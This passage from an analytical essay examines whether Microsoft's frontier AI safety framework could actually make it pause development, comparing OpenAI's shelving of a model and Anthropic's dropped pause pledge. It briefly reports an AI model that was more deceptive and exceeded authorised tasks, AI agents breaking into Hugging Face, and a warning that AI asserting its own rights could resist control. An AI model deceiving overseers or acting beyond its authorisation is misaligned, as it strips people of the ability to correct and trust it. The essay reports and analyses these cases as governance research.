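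This commitment is strong on paper because it covers development as well as release and makes no exception for what competitors are doing. But it sets no threshold for the danger at the center of Suleyman's doctrine, a model that people can't control. Microsoft added loss of control to its list in February 2026 and says it is still researching how to test for it and how much risk to accept. Without an agreed test, an executive who wanted to release a doubtful model would not have to overrule a failed result.

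The ratings also depend partly on what other companies have already released, because Microsoft considers how much a model adds to tools that people can already get. Suppose a rival releases a model in March that helps hackers, and Microsoft finishes an equally capable one in August. Microsoft's model might get a lower rating than it would have in February, because it adds little to what hackers already have. Microsoft aims to be three to six months behind the leaders, so this could happen with almost every model. The reasoning makes sense for misuse, since a hacker gains little from a second tool that does the same thing, but it makes much less sense for loss of control, because a second uncontrollable model is a new danger.

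Autonomy may be where the policy first costs Microsoft money. Suleyman told Fortune in September 2026 that AI models now write flawless code and break into computer systems. If he is right, the leading models are at or close to the high threshold for autonomy, and an MAI model that caught up with them would reach it too. Microsoft can train a model to refuse questions about nerve gas without losing many customers. But customers pay for a coding model because it works for days without help, which is the same ability that makes it dangerous. Microsoft could monitor such a model closely and argue that this lowers the risk to medium, and whether it made that argument honestly would be a good test of the policy.

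The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on release. Among other things, they must be satisfied that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Microsoft doesn't define those benefits, so revenue could presumably count. It also doesn't specify who would order a pause in training. The process is subject to internal audit and board oversight, and employees can report concerns anonymously, but no outsider has a veto.

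The law gives the safety doctrine a little force, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it breaches its own published framework. Microsoft earns that much operating income in about three and a half minutes, so bad publicity would matter more than the fine.

### Models that Microsoft only hosts

Microsoft's promises have always been weaker for models that other companies build. In its voluntary commitments of July 2023, Microsoft (2023) promised that independent experts would test, before release, any highly capable model it trained itself. For OpenAI's models on Azure, it promised only to refer customers to the test results OpenAI chose to publish.

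The current Framework keeps this division. It applies to Microsoft's own models, and to another company's model only if Microsoft retrains it with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The promise to pause therefore doesn't cover another company's model, however dangerous, that Microsoft only offers on Azure or uses in Copilot.

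Hennis found that the code of conduct makes the same distinction. It doesn't cover other models just because Microsoft uses or hosts them. Copilot usually chooses a model automatically, so a customer could move from a covered model to an uncovered one without noticing.

Hosted models still have to meet some standards. Microsoft's broader AI governance program covers everything it develops or deploys, and the company rebuilt the program's main rulebook in the past year, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). It also has a central review before release. Microsoft could use the program to reject a supplier's model, but it hasn't made the same public promise to do so.

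For example, in a September 2026 essay, Suleyman argued that Anthropic is training Claude to believe that it may be conscious and may deserve independence. He warned that an AI that thinks its rights are under attack could become impossible to control, and predicted "a disastrous impact on the wellbeing of humanity" if companies build AI this way (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). Microsoft nevertheless remains an investor in Anthropic, sells its models and rents it computing power.

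This falls short of a broken promise, because Suleyman was warning about where Anthropic's methods could lead, not claiming that today's Claude is out of control. He also has a commercial interest in criticizing a competitor, so the warning may be stronger than his real belief. But if he believes it, he thinks one of Microsoft's suppliers is heading toward the kind of AI nobody should build, and Microsoft is helping to pay for it. Constantin also noted that in June Suleyman said Microsoft wanted to "eliminate" what it pays Anthropic. Replacing Claude with MAI models would make Microsoft less dependent on Anthropic, but the savings alone would be reason enough to do it.

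Microsoft faced a similar choice after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The incident looked a lot like a loss of control, but Nadella responded by recommending keeping a second supplier, and OpenAI remained one of Microsoft's largest customers the following quarter.

### Cases in which Microsoft has said no

Microsoft has given up business on ethical grounds before. In June 2022 it said it would retire tools meant to detect emotions from faces, and it began requiring customers to apply for access to facial recognition. In 2024 its researchers described VALL-E 2, a system that imitates a person's voice from a few seconds of speech, and said they had no plans to release it because people could use it for impersonation. In September 2025 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced that the company had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense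 ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit was using Azure for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

The last case is the most relevant, because Microsoft withdrew computing power from a customer that was already using it. The company's contracts evidently allow this, at least when a customer breaks the terms of service. But Microsoft acted after a newspaper investigation and protests by its own employees, and it kept its other work for the ministry. The revenue it risked was probably tiny compared with what OpenAI or Anthropic pays.

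All of these decisions came before the superintelligence doctrine, and they concerned how people might misuse a tool that worked as intended. An uncontrollable model could cause harm even if no customer misused it.

The known limits on Microsoft's larger projects, namely the cap on model size in its OpenAI contract and the data center pauses of early 2025, had commercial causes. The doctrine is also unlikely to stop a building, because the *Frontier Governance Framework* sets conditions for models but not for sites.

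Even if Microsoft has never held back a model under the doctrine, that would be weak evidence that the doctrine has no effect. MAI models have mostly been smaller and cheaper than the leading models, so they may well not have reached a high-risk threshold that would call for a pause. Microsoft might also drop a dangerous model in training without telling anyone, or fix it and release it a few months late.

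Hearing of no pause is only weak evidence that Microsoft would break its promise, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that Microsoft would keep its promise or break it. Suppose also that there is a 20 percent chance that a model has already crossed a threshold, and a 50 percent chance that the public would hear about a pause. A company that keeps its promise would then have produced a known pause only 10 percent of the time, so hearing of none would lower our confidence in Microsoft from 50 percent to about 47 percent. If ten models had clearly crossed the threshold and Microsoft had released them all unchanged, the lack of a known pause would be damning.

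### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

OpenAI and Anthropic have faced harder tests, because their models are at the frontier. Both have also promised to pay for enormous amounts of computing power.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relayed that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

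OpenAI withheld a finished model for reasons very close to Suleyman's, even though it has much less money than Microsoft and depends far more on its models. Demand was strong at the time, and a new release would have helped it pay its bills. Its decision is good evidence against the strongest form of the lock-in argument. OpenAI (2026) also wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

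But OpenAI didn't stop developing AI. Its customers could keep using the previous model, its data centers stayed useful, and a better model was on sale about seven weeks after the news broke. Suppose a new model brings in an extra $1 billion a month. A six-week delay would cost $1.5 billion. A two-year halt would cost $24 billion from that model alone, and the company would also lose customers as its rivals pulled ahead. OpenAI's decision shows that a company with heavy commitments can accept a short delay, but it is little evidence of whether one could accept a long halt.

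The case also did not test Microsoft's own doctrine, because OpenAI withheld the model and Microsoft never had to decide whether to sell it. If OpenAI had released it with the same test results, the *Frontier Governance Framework* would not have required Microsoft to keep it off Azure.

Anthropic's record bears more directly on halting development, because in February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not. People who consider the company unsafe include this decision among their complaints (The Next Web, 2026, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). Amodei has since called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible," International Business Times reported, although he wants the industry to slow down.

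The lesson for Microsoft is that a company can withdraw a promise to pause before it ever has to keep it. Microsoft reviews its Framework at least once a year and promises only to publish important changes within 30 days of adopting them. It could weaken the pause clause as a deadline approached without technically breaking it. (So far it has done the opposite. The February 2026 version of the Framework added loss of control and manipulation to its list, in the same month that Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitments.)

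Microsoft's promise to stop may have survived because the company gave up less by making it. A company several months behind the frontier is less likely to be the first to meet a danger that it can't manage. If the MAI models catch up, Microsoft will have to give up more to keep the clause, and Anthropic's example will matter most then.

Rivalry alone could explain Anthropic's retreat, so the retreat doesn't show that spending on data centers causes companies to abandon their promises. But Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, connects the spending to the rivalry. Frontier laboratories have to earn a profit on the money the industry is spending, which Goldman Sachs estimates at more than $7 trillion over five years, and Mills argues that they can do so only by outpacing their competitors. On this view, the spending makes falling behind more damaging.

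### What Suleyman's call for coordination shows

In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow frontier AI development. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards that would limit the pace. Altman and Musk supported him (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Nadella welcomed what he called "deliberate pacing," according to Bishop. Suleyman told Fortune that "now's the time for coordination."

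Skeptics can take this as an admission that Microsoft can't stop alone. Suleyman had already argued in his essay that solving the collective action problem would take coordination between companies and governments. If a company will stop only when its rivals do, its promise not to build uncontrollable AI means little while even one rival refuses to stop.

Suleyman could want coordination even if Microsoft were able to stop by itself. An uncontrollable model built by Google would threaten everyone, including Microsoft's customers, so one company's restraint doesn't remove the danger. His statement to Axios also included no condition about competitors. His call for coordination is therefore better evidence that he thinks stopping alone would not be enough than that he thinks Microsoft couldn't do it.

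Coordination could also make stopping affordable. Azure takes in $23 billion a quarter from customers other than OpenAI. If it lost a tenth of that because Microsoft refused to sell a new model that Amazon and Google were selling, Microsoft would lose $2.3 billion a quarter. If all three refused, those customers would have no better alternative, and Microsoft would avoid most of that loss, though it might still struggle to fill its new data centers.

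Suleyman's proposal is much weaker than an agreement to stop. He defined coordination as "disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties." A company could disclose everything and still build as fast as it liked. Disclosure might help indirectly by letting companies see each other hold back, as in the more hopeful version of Fudenberg and Koh's model. But Suleyman listed several unsolved problems, including who the neutral third party would be, what the evaluators would do inside each company and when they would start. Amodei, by comparison, offered to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic on the same terms as employees.

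Suleyman wouldn't say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that neither Microsoft nor Meta had publicly accepted the coordination proposal by September 20. The Information's *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?* nonetheless counted Microsoft's leaders among those who had made similar calls to slow down. Both accounts can be right, because a company can welcome a slower pace without accepting a limit.

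Microsoft had a legal reason to be careful. On September 18, four consumers filed an antitrust complaint against four of its rivals, alleging that the push to slow down was an agreement to hold back product improvements. Neither Microsoft nor Meta is a defendant. Competing companies generally can't agree to limit what they sell, and AI executives have suggested that a joint slowdown would need the government's consent. President Trump has shown no interest in slowing AI down, so for now antitrust law may prevent an agreement that would make restraint easier.

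Microsoft also stood to gain if others slowed down and it didn't, because a company three to six months behind the leaders could catch up during a six-month pause that applied only to them. However, Microsoft would lose some of its income from OpenAI and Anthropic if they slowed down. Suleyman told CNBC on the day of the complaint that the industry's change of heart was responsible and not self-interested. That may well be true of him, but the call would be more convincing if Microsoft had named a limit it would accept itself.

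Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that the leading companies should stop using their vast computing power to improve their models. This limit would fit Microsoft's business unusually well, because the company could keep most of its data centers busy running existing models for customers. Kokotajlo proposes it because he doesn't believe anyone can scale AI safely, a more pessimistic view than Suleyman's. Outsiders could also check a limit on training much more easily than a promise to stop when a model can't be aligned, but Microsoft's Framework contains no limit of this kind.
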